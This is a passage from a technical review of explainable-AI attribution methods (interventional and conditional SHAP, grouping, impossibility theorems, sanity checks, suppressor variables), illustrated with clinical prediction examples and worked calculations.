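Janzing and colleagues also tested interventional and conditional scores on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human movement. They used linear models and took the correct score of feature $j$ to be its weight times its distance from the average, $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$. Interventional scores had much smaller errors, but the conditional method was bound to do worse because that formula is the interventional score of a linear model. Aas and colleagues instead took the conditional scores as correct and found the standard SHAP approximation inaccurate. Both tests measure how much the two kinds of score differ, but they can't show which definition is right.

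The word "interventional" can also mislead, because the intervention changes the inputs to a piece of software. Janzing and colleagues distinguish these inputs from a patient's real features, and they claim only that the inputs cause the algorithm's output. The score does not measure what the same change would do to a person.

### Predictions for impossible patients

Aas and colleagues argue that a value function should come as close as possible to the model's prediction for a patient when only some of the patient's features are known. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. A guess that ignores the correlation between pulse and blood pressure discards information.

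Breaking that correlation also means running the model on patients who could not exist. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* (Liu and Ungar, 2021) gives the example of body mass index, which cannot change while height and weight stay the same. Chen and colleagues credit Frye, Feige and Rowat with the general objection that interventional scores rely on "impossible data points". In the sepsis example, pairing each patient's pulse with the blood pressure of a random other patient produces readings that differ by more than 1.34 in about 34% of pairs, compared with 0.3% of real patients.

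Such inputs cause no problem for a linear model, which applies the same formula everywhere. A flexible model has learned nothing about them, so its output can be arbitrary. Liu and Ungar cite Hooker and Mentch, who warn against permuting features for this reason, and interventional Shapley values have the same problem.

Interventional scores can depend heavily on patients who almost never occur. Suppose a model predicts $2P$, but adds 10 whenever the pulse exceeds the drop in blood pressure by more than 2. Fewer than one in 200,000 real patients meet this condition, so tests on hospital data would probably miss it. For the patient with $P = B = 1$, the prediction is still 2. But the interventional method combines this patient's pulse with everyone's blood pressure, and about 16% of those combinations trigger the extra 10 points. The interventional scores change from $(2, 0)$ to about $(2.79,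 -0.79)$, so low blood pressure now appears to lower the patient's risk. The conditional scores stay at $(1.1, 0.9)$.

Defenders of interventional scores can reply that the altered model does depend on blood pressure. A faulty cuff could send it the combination that working monitors never produce, and the hospital would want to know that the alarm might then go off. This reply is sound if the explanation is for engineers who maintain the software, but it does not help a doctor who wants to know why an ordinary patient with working monitors received a high score.

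The conditional method has its own practical weakness, because it needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that taking this distribution directly from the records can give all features equal credit, even if the model uses only one. This happens when every reading in a patient's file is unique to that patient, so the only record that matches any of the readings is the patient's own. Whichever feature comes first then receives the whole score, and averaging over orders divides the credit equally. Including records with similar readings avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the readings must be. Aas and colleagues instead draw the missing values from an estimated distribution, such as a multivariate normal, but the scores are right only if that distribution describes the patients well.

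Some researchers see these problems as reasons to look beyond both methods. According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and co-authors (2020) considered having two conflicting versions an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-based attribution. Liu and Ungar report that Kumar's group also found limits with nonlinear models, because the method has to express every prediction as a sum of separate contributions. Agreeing on a value function would not remove that difficulty.

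*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the value function depends on both the model's output and the density of the data, so combinations of feature values that almost never occur count for little. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if changing it affects neither the output nor the density. However, the scores add up to a difference in density-weighted output, so a doctor can no longer read them as parts of the predicted risk.

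### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues use three examples to argue that both value functions are legitimate and that the choice depends on what one wants to know. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they credit only features that the model uses, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations between features.

Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to the records of 25,535 people in NHANES, an American health survey, to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, then included it in the explanation. The interventional method gave BMI a score of zero. The conditional method gave it credit and shrank the scores of the four features in the model. Conditional scores therefore depend on which unused columns the analyst chooses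 to list, which makes published explanations harder to compare.

In the second example, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The applicant's predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They conclude that the interventional method better serves a rejected applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responded to.

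This result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. For a linear score, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to the average removes that amount. No other ranking could do better on this test than the interventional one. The experiment is more useful for showing a drawback of the conditional ranking, which leads some applicants to change features that the model ignores. It changed only the model's inputs, so it doesn't show whether an applicant who made such changes would be more likely to repay.

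The third example concerns scientific discovery, where the particular model matters less. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores, once using interventional scores and once using conditional scores. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than a random list would, and the conditional ranking found more than the interventional one at each position.

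The scores differ because the lasso may drop a gene that matters and keep a correlated one. Interventional scoring gives the dropped gene no credit, while conditional scoring gives it part of the kept gene's credit, which raises its rank.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads the weight across correlated genes during training. Interventional scores recovered more of the true genes for the elastic net than for the lasso, and did about as well as conditional scores for the lasso. The conditional calculation had taken six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. For a researcher looking for candidate genes, changing the model can therefore take less computing time than changing the explanation method.

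Scores "true to the data" do not identify causes in general. They did in the gene experiment because Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended directly on genes in the dataset, with no unmeasured condition influencing both the genes and the response. Even then, conditional scoring credits a gene that a lasso dropped if it is correlated with a selected one, whether or not the lasso was right to drop it. If the lasso correctly selects a gene that matters and drops a neighbour that has no effect, and the two are correlated at 0.9, the same calculation as for $2P$ gives the first gene 55% of the credit and the second 45% in a patient in whom both are equally active.

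In the sepsis example, too, the credit for blood pressure reflects only an association. The danger of treating associations as causes is clearer in the NHANES model, where a higher systolic blood pressure and a larger waist both *lowered* the predicted risk of death. The conditional scores for the same four features were similar. Whichever value function a doctor chose, the scores would not justify raising a patient's blood pressure.

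Calling conditional scores "true to the data" can overstate even what they show about association. Ter-Minassian and colleagues point out that a conditional score still describes changes in the model's output, so it reflects the data only as well as the model does. If a model predicts the same average risk for every patient, every feature has a conditional score of zero, even if blood pressure and the outcome are almost perfectly correlated.

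### Which reference population do current tools use?

Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend using the clinical question to choose the reference distribution, the population from which a method draws its missing values. For example, interventional scores suit a check on whether a model uses a patient's sex. They recommend Shapley values that build in causal knowledge for justifying a treatment decision, if doctors know enough to draw the causal graph.

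Readers often cannot tell which version was used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the interventional one aside. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the interventional version as the default in KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP algorithm. TreeSHAP, the variant for decision trees, offers an interventional option and another that estimates conditional averages from the trees' splits. Two analysts can therefore run "SHAP" correctly on the same model and get different scores. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state which value function they used.

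The 2026 paper on conditional scores addresses how to estimate the unknown distribution. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many datasets, often synthetic ones, that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Using one to estimate the conditional averages could let the analyst avoid assuming, say, that all the readings are normally distributed. It would make the conditional scores easier to obtain without changing what they mean.

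Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, take the idea of being true to the data further by estimating Shapley values without access to the model. Their tool receives only a table of inputs and a hidden model's predictions for them. To train it, they generated synthetic datasets from random structural causal models, fitted a small neural network to each, and computed that network's Shapley values, which the tool learned to estimate.

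Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that the tool cannot recover the hidden model's own scores, because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. For example, the sepsis model with the extra 10 points would make exactly the same predictions as $2P$ on almost any hospital's records, but its interventional scores differ. The tool can return only the scores that were typical for such data among the networks it trained on. It could help a regulator who has no access to a company's model, but a regulator who relied on it could miss the unusual behaviour that an audit is meant to find.

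These scores are not causal either, even though causal models were used in training. Those models generated realistic tables, but the tool learned to reproduce the Shapley values of predictive networks. If two columns share a hidden cause, such a network will use both, and the tool learns to credit both.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

Much of the dispute is about how to divide credit between correlated features, so one response is to give them a single score as a group. If pulse and blood pressure are grouped, the patient with $P = B = 1$ gets a group score of 2 under both value functions, whether the model is $2P$, $2B$ or $P + B$.

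Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group of features as one player in the Shapley formula. They suggest grouping features either by meaning, such as everything about a house's location, or by statistical dependence. Grouping also reduces computation, because the number of terms in the formula doubles with every added player. Dividing 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than ten trillion.

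A simpler approach is to score every feature and add up the scores within each group. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose a model's output is just a patient's lactate level, which is measured by a blood test used in sepsis. The model uses neither $P$ nor $B$, which are now exact copies of each other, each correlated at 0.6 with lactate. For a patient whose pulse and lactate are one standard deviation above average and whose blood pressure is one below, conditional scores computed separately give pulse and blood pressure 0.2 each, 0.4 in total, and lactate 0.6. When pulse and blood pressure are scored as a group, they get 0.3 and lactate gets 0.7.

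The extra 0.1 comes from counting the same information twice. With three players, at least one of the copies precedes lactate in two thirds of the orders and takes part of its credit, compared with half of the orders when there are two players. A measurement can therefore look more important just because a hospital records more versions of it.

Interventional scores usually pose the opposite danger, because a group of related features can be important while each member scores low. Liu and Ungar trained random forests to predict survival in an early round of the NHANES survey. When they included systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse pressure (the difference between the first two), all three ranked below an index of poverty. When pulse pressure was the only blood pressure feature, it ranked third. When they combined the measurements into a single blood pressure feature, it ranked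 above everything except age and sex.

Their grouping changed the model as well as its explanation. They standardised the features in each group, added them together and trained a new forest on the sums, whereas Jullum and colleagues group the features of an existing model. The higher rank for blood pressure therefore applies to the new forest and is little evidence of how the original one worked. Adding features together also assumes that they should count equally and in the same direction, which a medical expert would have to confirm.

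Newer methods look for cheaper ways to score groups. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, avoid running the model on altered inputs altogether. They centre each feature and the model's output, multiply the two for every patient, and compare the sum of these products, $N$, with the sum of their absolute values, $D$. The score is

$$\text{CIR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{N}{D}\right),$$

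which is 1 if the feature and the output always deviate from their centres in the same direction and 0 if they always deviate in opposite directions. For a group, one adds up the products of all its members before taking the ratio.

The method never gives the model an impossible patient, but it violates the dummy axiom. For the model $2P$, the pulse scores exactly 1 and the unused blood pressure scores 0.99. Grouping the two barely changes the result, giving a score of 0.995. These scores correctly show that both readings move with the output, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them about which monitor the alarms depend on.

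Liu and Ungar had a more ambitious aim for grouping, which was to help choose interventions. Doctors rarely change systolic pressure alone, since drugs such as diuretics act on blood pressure generally, so a score for the whole group seems closer to a decision they could make. They write that one would ideally intervene on the upstream condition that causes all the correlated features. That requires knowing how the condition produces them, which one can't learn from a group score. In the sepsis example, a drug that returned both pulse and blood pressure to normal would still leave the patient's circulation failing.

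## Do explanations reliably show what the model has learned?

Chen and colleagues call interventional scores "true to the model" because a feature that the model ignores always scores zero. Readers usually make two inferences from scores that are invalid even for a model with a single input. A score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature, and a positive score does not show that raising the feature would raise the prediction.

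Suppose a model predicts how much a patient will improve after receiving $x$ litres of fluid:

$$f(x) = 1 - (x - 1)^2.$$

The prediction rises up to one litre and falls after that. Suppose the explanation compares each patient with someone who received no fluid. With only one feature, the Shapley value is then the whole difference $f(x) - f(0)$, which equals the prediction because $f(0) = 0$.

| Litres of fluid | Score for fluid | Slope of the prediction |
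|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.75 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |

At 1.5 litres the score is positive, although a little more fluid would lower the prediction. At 2 litres the score is zero, although the prediction is falling twice as fast as at 1.5 litres. The arithmetic is correct, since the model does predict more improvement with 1.5 litres than with none. But the score doesn't show how the prediction would change with slightly more fluid. That depends on the slope, and patients with 0.5 and 1.5 litres have the same score but opposite slopes.

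Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method for neural networks, gives the same scores. It averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance. Between 0 and 1.5 litres the slope falls steadily from 2 to −1, so the average is 0.5 and the score is again 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. With $\Phi_j$ for the scores and $\mu$ for the distribution of baseline inputs, it requires that

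$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - E_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP meet both conditions. The conditional version of SHAP fails the second condition when features are correlated, because it credits blood pressure in the model $2P$.

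The theorem applies when a reader uses the score to infer how the model behaves within some distance of a patient's actual value. It assumes that the feature varies continuously in that range and that the baseline includes values outside it. It also assumes that the class of models can produce any chosen shape inside the range and continue in straight pieces outside it, as neural networks of ordinary size can.

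Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the patient and any score, some model in the class has both. For example, suppose the fluid model's prediction falls in a straight line from 0.95 at 1.3 litres to 0.55 at 1.7, which fixes its behaviour near 1.5 litres. If the model predicts 3.75 for no fluid and follows a straight line from there to 0.95 at 1.3 litres, the score is −3. If that line starts at −9.25 instead, the score is +10. Completeness makes the score depend on the prediction at the baseline, and a flexible model can have almost any value there without changing near the patient.

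Now suppose the reader applies some rule to the score to decide whether the prediction rises or falls near the patient. Let specificity be the probability that the rule recognises a rising model, and sensitivity the probability that it recognises a falling one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss is right half the time in each case, so no rule based on the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same is true of rules for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values to make this kind of decision. It treated eligibility criteria with values near zero as having no effect on the trial's survival result.

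The guarantee covers the worst case, which leaves open whether scores work for most of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case, with models of the form $ax^n - x$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, but this needs a condition missing from their proposition, such as a baseline that averages zero. With $n = 2$, the sign is wrong 31% of the time for a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, but only 2% of the time for a single baseline value of 0.8, which their stated condition allows.

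Their experiments are better evidence about ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For a sample of test cases, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether the model's average output was higher above or below the feature's starting value. Then they checked whether the attribution score predicted that direction. They ran a similar test for whether the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and the plain gradient (the slope at the input) sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result matters less in practice, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know what one pixel does.

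The theorems still allow some reliable methods. One can recover a linear model's weights exactly from its scores if one also knows how far the patient is from the baseline. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If a model's output never changes faster than the feature does, a change of at least 0.01 in the output somewhere within a range of 0.05 means that the output differs from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. A dozen random queries within the range would then reveal a difference with a probability of about 93%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would require roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

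### Scores that fit the output

Completeness can also make an explanation look better tested than it is. *Explainability in action*, a comparison of methods on healthcare data, measured how closely explanations reproduced the model's predicted probabilities. SHAP scored a perfect 1.000 on all four datasets, but the paper notes that this follows from the way SHAP scores add up to the output and does not show that SHAP is superior. The fluid score at 1.5 litres would also pass this test.

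LIME can fail such a test because its small linear model only approximates the original model. On three of the datasets, the linear model predicted the same class as the original in 92% to 98% of cases. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, it did so in 54% of cases, so for nearly half of those patients it did not reproduce the decision it was meant to explain.

In 2025, researchers proposed a measure for a related failure called explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation justifies a prediction by working backwards from the output instead of following the path from input to output. The correlation-based score of Sengupta and colleagues illustrates the risk, since it rated an unused blood pressure reading almost as highly as the pulse. In the 2025 experiments, LIME and SHAP were also prone to inversion in tables, images and text, particularly when the data contained spurious correlations.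 The researchers reduced the problem by adding a forward check, which involves altering the inputs and observing the model's response.

The experiments used synthetic data, so they do not show how common inversion is in hospital models. Its frequency is hard to measure in real models because grading an explanation requires knowing what the model computes, and people want explanations when they do not know that.

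### What disagreement between methods reveals

When the right answer is unknown, researchers often compare methods with one another. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Conflicting explanations can both describe the model correctly. For example, for the sepsis model $P + B$ and a patient with $P = 2$ and $B = 0$, SHAP gives scores of 2 and 0, while the slopes are 1 and 1.

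*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of models trained on Australian hospital records. One task was to predict whether a ward patient would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. The explanations agreed on the most important feature for 84% of patients, on the top two for 20% and on the top three for less than 3%. For a second task, predicting children's readmission to hospital, they agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. The comparison included different models as well as different explanation methods, so differences between the models account for some of the disagreement.

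The hospital had also recorded which measurement set off each alert. When SHAP was applied to boosted trees, the top feature matched the trigger in 48% of correctly predicted cases. For a neural network, it matched in 69% with SHAP and 73% with deep Taylor decomposition, which traces the output back through the network's layers. Much of the difference came from patients whose top feature was length of stay, which cannot trigger an alert. When Brankovic and colleagues excluded these patients, the match rose to between 75% and 80% for all three. Agreement with the real trigger is useful to a clinician, but it does not measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If the tree model relied on length of stay, its excluded explanations were faithful, and the comparison had counted them as errors.

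Applying several methods to the same model removes that ambiguity, and the results still vary widely:

| Source | Task | Agreement between methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* | Predicting diabetes | Highest rank correlation 0.11, among SHAP, LIME and permutation importance |
| *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) | Sorting medical abstracts | Average of 0.31 between SHAP and LIME, the highest of any pair |
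| *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* | Staging hepatitis C | SHAP and LIME shared one to four of the top five features |
| *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* | Predicting heart failure | SHAP and LIME had the same top three features |

LIME samples altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same patient can differ, which adds noise to some of these comparisons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much explanations changed when numerical features were grouped into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between repeated runs. With three bins, SHAP's scores shifted by about 5% of the total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. Some explanations changed substantially even though the prediction barely did.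 The top features kept their places, which suggests that readers should put little weight on the rest of the list.

The heart failure paper treats agreement between methods as strong evidence that its three features are the core predictors regardless of method. However, SHAP and LIME both work by altering inputs, so they can share an error. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) tested explanations directly against a model that uses explicit rules to predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. They ranked patient attributes with a weighting scheme borrowed from document search, and this ranking agreed moderately with SHAP and LIME. But when they altered the attributes and observed the predictions, counting how often each attribute appeared in the active rules was more faithful to the model.

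### Testing an explanation by scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should usually change if the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps based on the plain gradient changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even after randomization had erased everything the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

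In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label seven. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, in a pattern a viewer could easily accept as an explanation. A plausible-looking explanation was therefore a poor guide to what the network had learned.

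Later work showed that the randomisation test cannot rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent result, because two random maps have nothing in common. They also blurred patches of images and measured how well each method had predicted the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients here, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test.

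Part of the reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, changing the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues found that one such network's outputs after randomisation were still correlated with its original outputs, so its explanations should have stayed partly the same.

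Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the methods that leave gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, give different explanations when the weights are randomised. Such a result shows that the explanations depend at least partly on the model, but the fluid score would almost certainly pass as well, because a randomly chosen curve is very unlikely to give the same score.

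Some checks test whether an explanation changes when the model's behaviour doesn't. A catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes one that shifts all the inputs and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The network's later computations and outputs stay the same, so any change in the explanation comes from something other than the model's behaviour.

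### Changing inputs and internal activations

Testing the model directly avoids having to infer its behaviour from a summary. To find out what the fluid model predicts beyond 1.5 litres, researchers can enter 1.6 and see the output fall from 0.75 to 0.64. They can also check a feature ranking by changing the inputs. *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection* describes a model that detects attacks on hospital networks. Replacing the feature that SHAP or LIME ranked first lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a random feature. LIME's linear model accounted for only about a third of the variation in the detector's output near the input being explained, but its top-ranked feature did influence the prediction.

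A query shows only what the model does for the inputs tried. For example, the sepsis model adds 10 points when the pulse exceeds the drop in blood pressure by more than 2. For a patient with $P = B = 1$, changing $B$ to 0 leaves the output at 2, but changing it to −1.5 raises the output to 12. Someone has to decide which changes matter, and large changes may describe patients who could not exist. Critics also object that tests of this kind reward explanations for crediting features that are not associated with the outcome.

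Changing the inputs also cannot reveal how a network arrives at its output. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, $h_1 = P + B$ and $h_2 = P - B$, where $B$ is blood pressure, and outputs their sum. The output is always $2P$, so changing blood pressure never affects it, and an interventional score of zero for blood pressure is correct. A second network might compute $P$ in both units and give identical outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, addresses this problem by changing the activations, the values those parts pass to one another.

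One can tell the two networks apart with activation patching, which copies an activation from one patient's run into another's. Take two patients with the same pulse, $P = 1$, but blood pressure values of $B = 1$ and $B = -1$. In the first network, the first patient's hidden values are 2 and 0, and the second patient's are 0 and 2. Copying the second patient's $h_2$ into the first patient's run raises the output from 2 to 4. In the second network, the same step leaves the output unchanged. The first network therefore uses blood pressure internally, but the two units cancel its effect. This is stronger evidence than a score because one changes the part in question and observes the result. In a large network, though, patching may create a combination of activations that no real input would produce, the same weakness as running a model on impossible patients.

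Some models are designed to make such interventions easier. Concept bottleneck models, which Umbrico and colleagues discuss, compute human-readable concepts before making a prediction, and users can edit a concept to see how the prediction changes.

Even a complete account of a network's computation describes only the network. Every step of the calculation is visible in the two-unit example, but pulse has no effect on the outcome in the hospital where circulatory failure drives both. In another hospital, a fast pulse might itself harm patients, with $Y = 2P + U_Y$, and training there could produce the same weights. Before anyone uses an explanation to choose a treatment, Brankovic and colleagues therefore require that explanation methods agree, that the model respond to changed inputs, and that the changed predictions match what happens to real patients.

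## Does a high score mean that a feature is informative about the outcome?

A feature can change a model's output and improve its accuracy without being associated with the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, so a reading of 150 is more alarming in a 30-year-old than in a 70-year-old. A good model therefore needs the patient's age as an input, although age alone would not help to predict the disease.

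Suppose healthy pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age in years, and the model's output is the excess over that:

$$f = \text{reading} - 100 - 0.5 \times \text{age}.$$

If the average patient is 50 years old and has a reading of 130, a 70-year-old with a reading of 150 gets interventional Shapley values of +20 for the reading and −10 for age. A 30-year-old, also with a reading of 150, gets +20 and +10. The disease is equally common at every age in this population, but a reader could easily conclude from these values that old age protects against it.

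### Features that only remove noise

Stefan Haufe and co-workers used two small examples in a 2014 paper on brain imaging to show how suppressors arise. In the simpler one, which the 2026 paper calls Example B, the outcome $Y$ and a feature $X_2$ are independent, and the other feature is

$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

The best model is $f = X_1 + X_2$, which always equals $Y$. It gives both features a weight of 1, although $X_2$ alone has no predictive value.

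This is the same formula as the sepsis model $P + B$. If all the features average zero, a patient with a value of 1 on both features gets interventional scores of $(1, 1)$ from either model. But pulse and blood pressure are both strongly correlated with the outcome in the sepsis example, while $X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$. Interventional scores therefore cannot distinguish a feature that is correlated with the outcome from one that is not.

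The suppressor also gets credit under conditional scores. Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables, and a patient has $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, so $X_1 = -1$. Learning $X_2$ first leaves the expected output at 0. Learning $X_1$ first lowers it to −0.5, and learning $X_2$ then raises it to 1, a change of 1.5. Averaged over the two orders, $X_2$ gets 0.75 and $X_1$ gets 0.25, so most of the credit goes to $X_2$, which is unrelated to the outcome.

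Example A includes noise that the model cannot remove completely. The outcome is $Y = 1$ or $Y = -1$ with equal probability, and the features are

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Since $X_2$ shares some of the noise in $X_1$, one can use it to estimate that noise. The best estimate of $H_1$ is $c(s_1/s_2)X_2$, and subtracting it from $X_1$ gives the best classifier. If one scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1, they are

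$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio $c\,s_1/s_2$ is about 1.01, so the weights are 0.70 on the informative feature $X_1$ and −0.71 on the uninformative feature $X_2$. Using $X_2$ to correct $X_1$ raises accuracy from 87% with $X_1$ alone to 97%, even though a classifier given only $X_2$ performs at chance.

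Haufe and his co-authors point out that a suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large, but its size depends partly on the units. Recording $X_2$ in units ten times larger would make its weight ten times larger relative to that of $X_1$. When both features are measured in standard deviations, the weights are 0.94 and −0.50, and in this example the suppressor's weight is always smaller in magnitude. Standardising the features therefore makes the suppressor look less important, but its weight is still not zero.

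### The statistical association property

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed that a feature highlighted by an explanation should have an actual statistical relationship to the outcome. Later papers call this the statistical association property. With $e_j$ for the score of feature $X_j$, it requires that

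$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent}.$$

A method can meet this requirement and still give an informative feature a score of zero. Even a method that gave every feature a score of zero would meet it, so Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

Most popular methods lack the property. In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues showed that gradients, deep Taylor decomposition and a related method called layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights when the model is linear, so all three credit suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out formulas for many more methods in Example A. LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and both versions of SHAP all gave the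 suppressor a non-zero score. So did counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision.

A suppressor's Shapley value can depend on the value function. Suppose $v(S)$ is the share of the outcome's variance explained by a linear model fitted to the features in $S$. In the numerical example, $X_1$ alone explains 56%, the suppressor $X_2$ alone explains nothing, and the two together explain 78%. The suppressor's Shapley value is 11 points, the average of the 0 points it explains alone and the 22 it adds to $X_1$. Fitting a model for every subset takes a lot of computation, so an analyst may instead fit only the full model and divide up its explained variance, giving each feature its weight times its correlation with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor then scores zero, because its correlation with the outcome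 is zero.

Two other methods in their analysis pass because they use the average output at each value of a single feature. In Example A, this average is 0 for every value of $X_2$. Conditional SHAP uses the same average when $X_2$ comes first, but it also counts what $X_2$ adds once $X_1$ is known.

### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Ablation tests, which remove or scramble a highly ranked feature, do not reveal that the feature is a suppressor. Removing $X_2$ from the classifier in Example A lowers its accuracy from 97% to 87%, and shuffling $X_2$ lowers it to 81%. An explanation that ranks the suppressor highly would therefore pass as faithful. Accuracy is still 87% if the classifier is retrained without $X_2$, because no model can do better with $X_1$ alone.

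| Measure in Example A | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature is shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

Haufe and colleagues argue that these tests share the limitations of the methods they assess. Ablation gives good evidence that a feature contributes to the model's accuracy, but a feature can contribute by removing noise.

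Using a transparent model does not help either. Anyone can read the weights 0.70 and −0.71 directly, but readers may be just as tempted to treat the second as a sign of association. A sparse model has fewer features to check, but a method that selects features for their contribution to accuracy is likely to keep a suppressor. Comparing many good models exposed the arbitrary choice between pulse and blood pressure, but it also fails here. A linear regression on $X_1$ alone has twice the squared error of one that uses both features, so every near-optimal linear model relies on $X_2$.

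*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to generalised additive models, which many researchers regard as interpretable. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. In the blood pressure example, the curve for age would slope downwards, and a reader could wrongly conclude that older people have a lower risk of disease.

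### Scoring features by their covariance with the output

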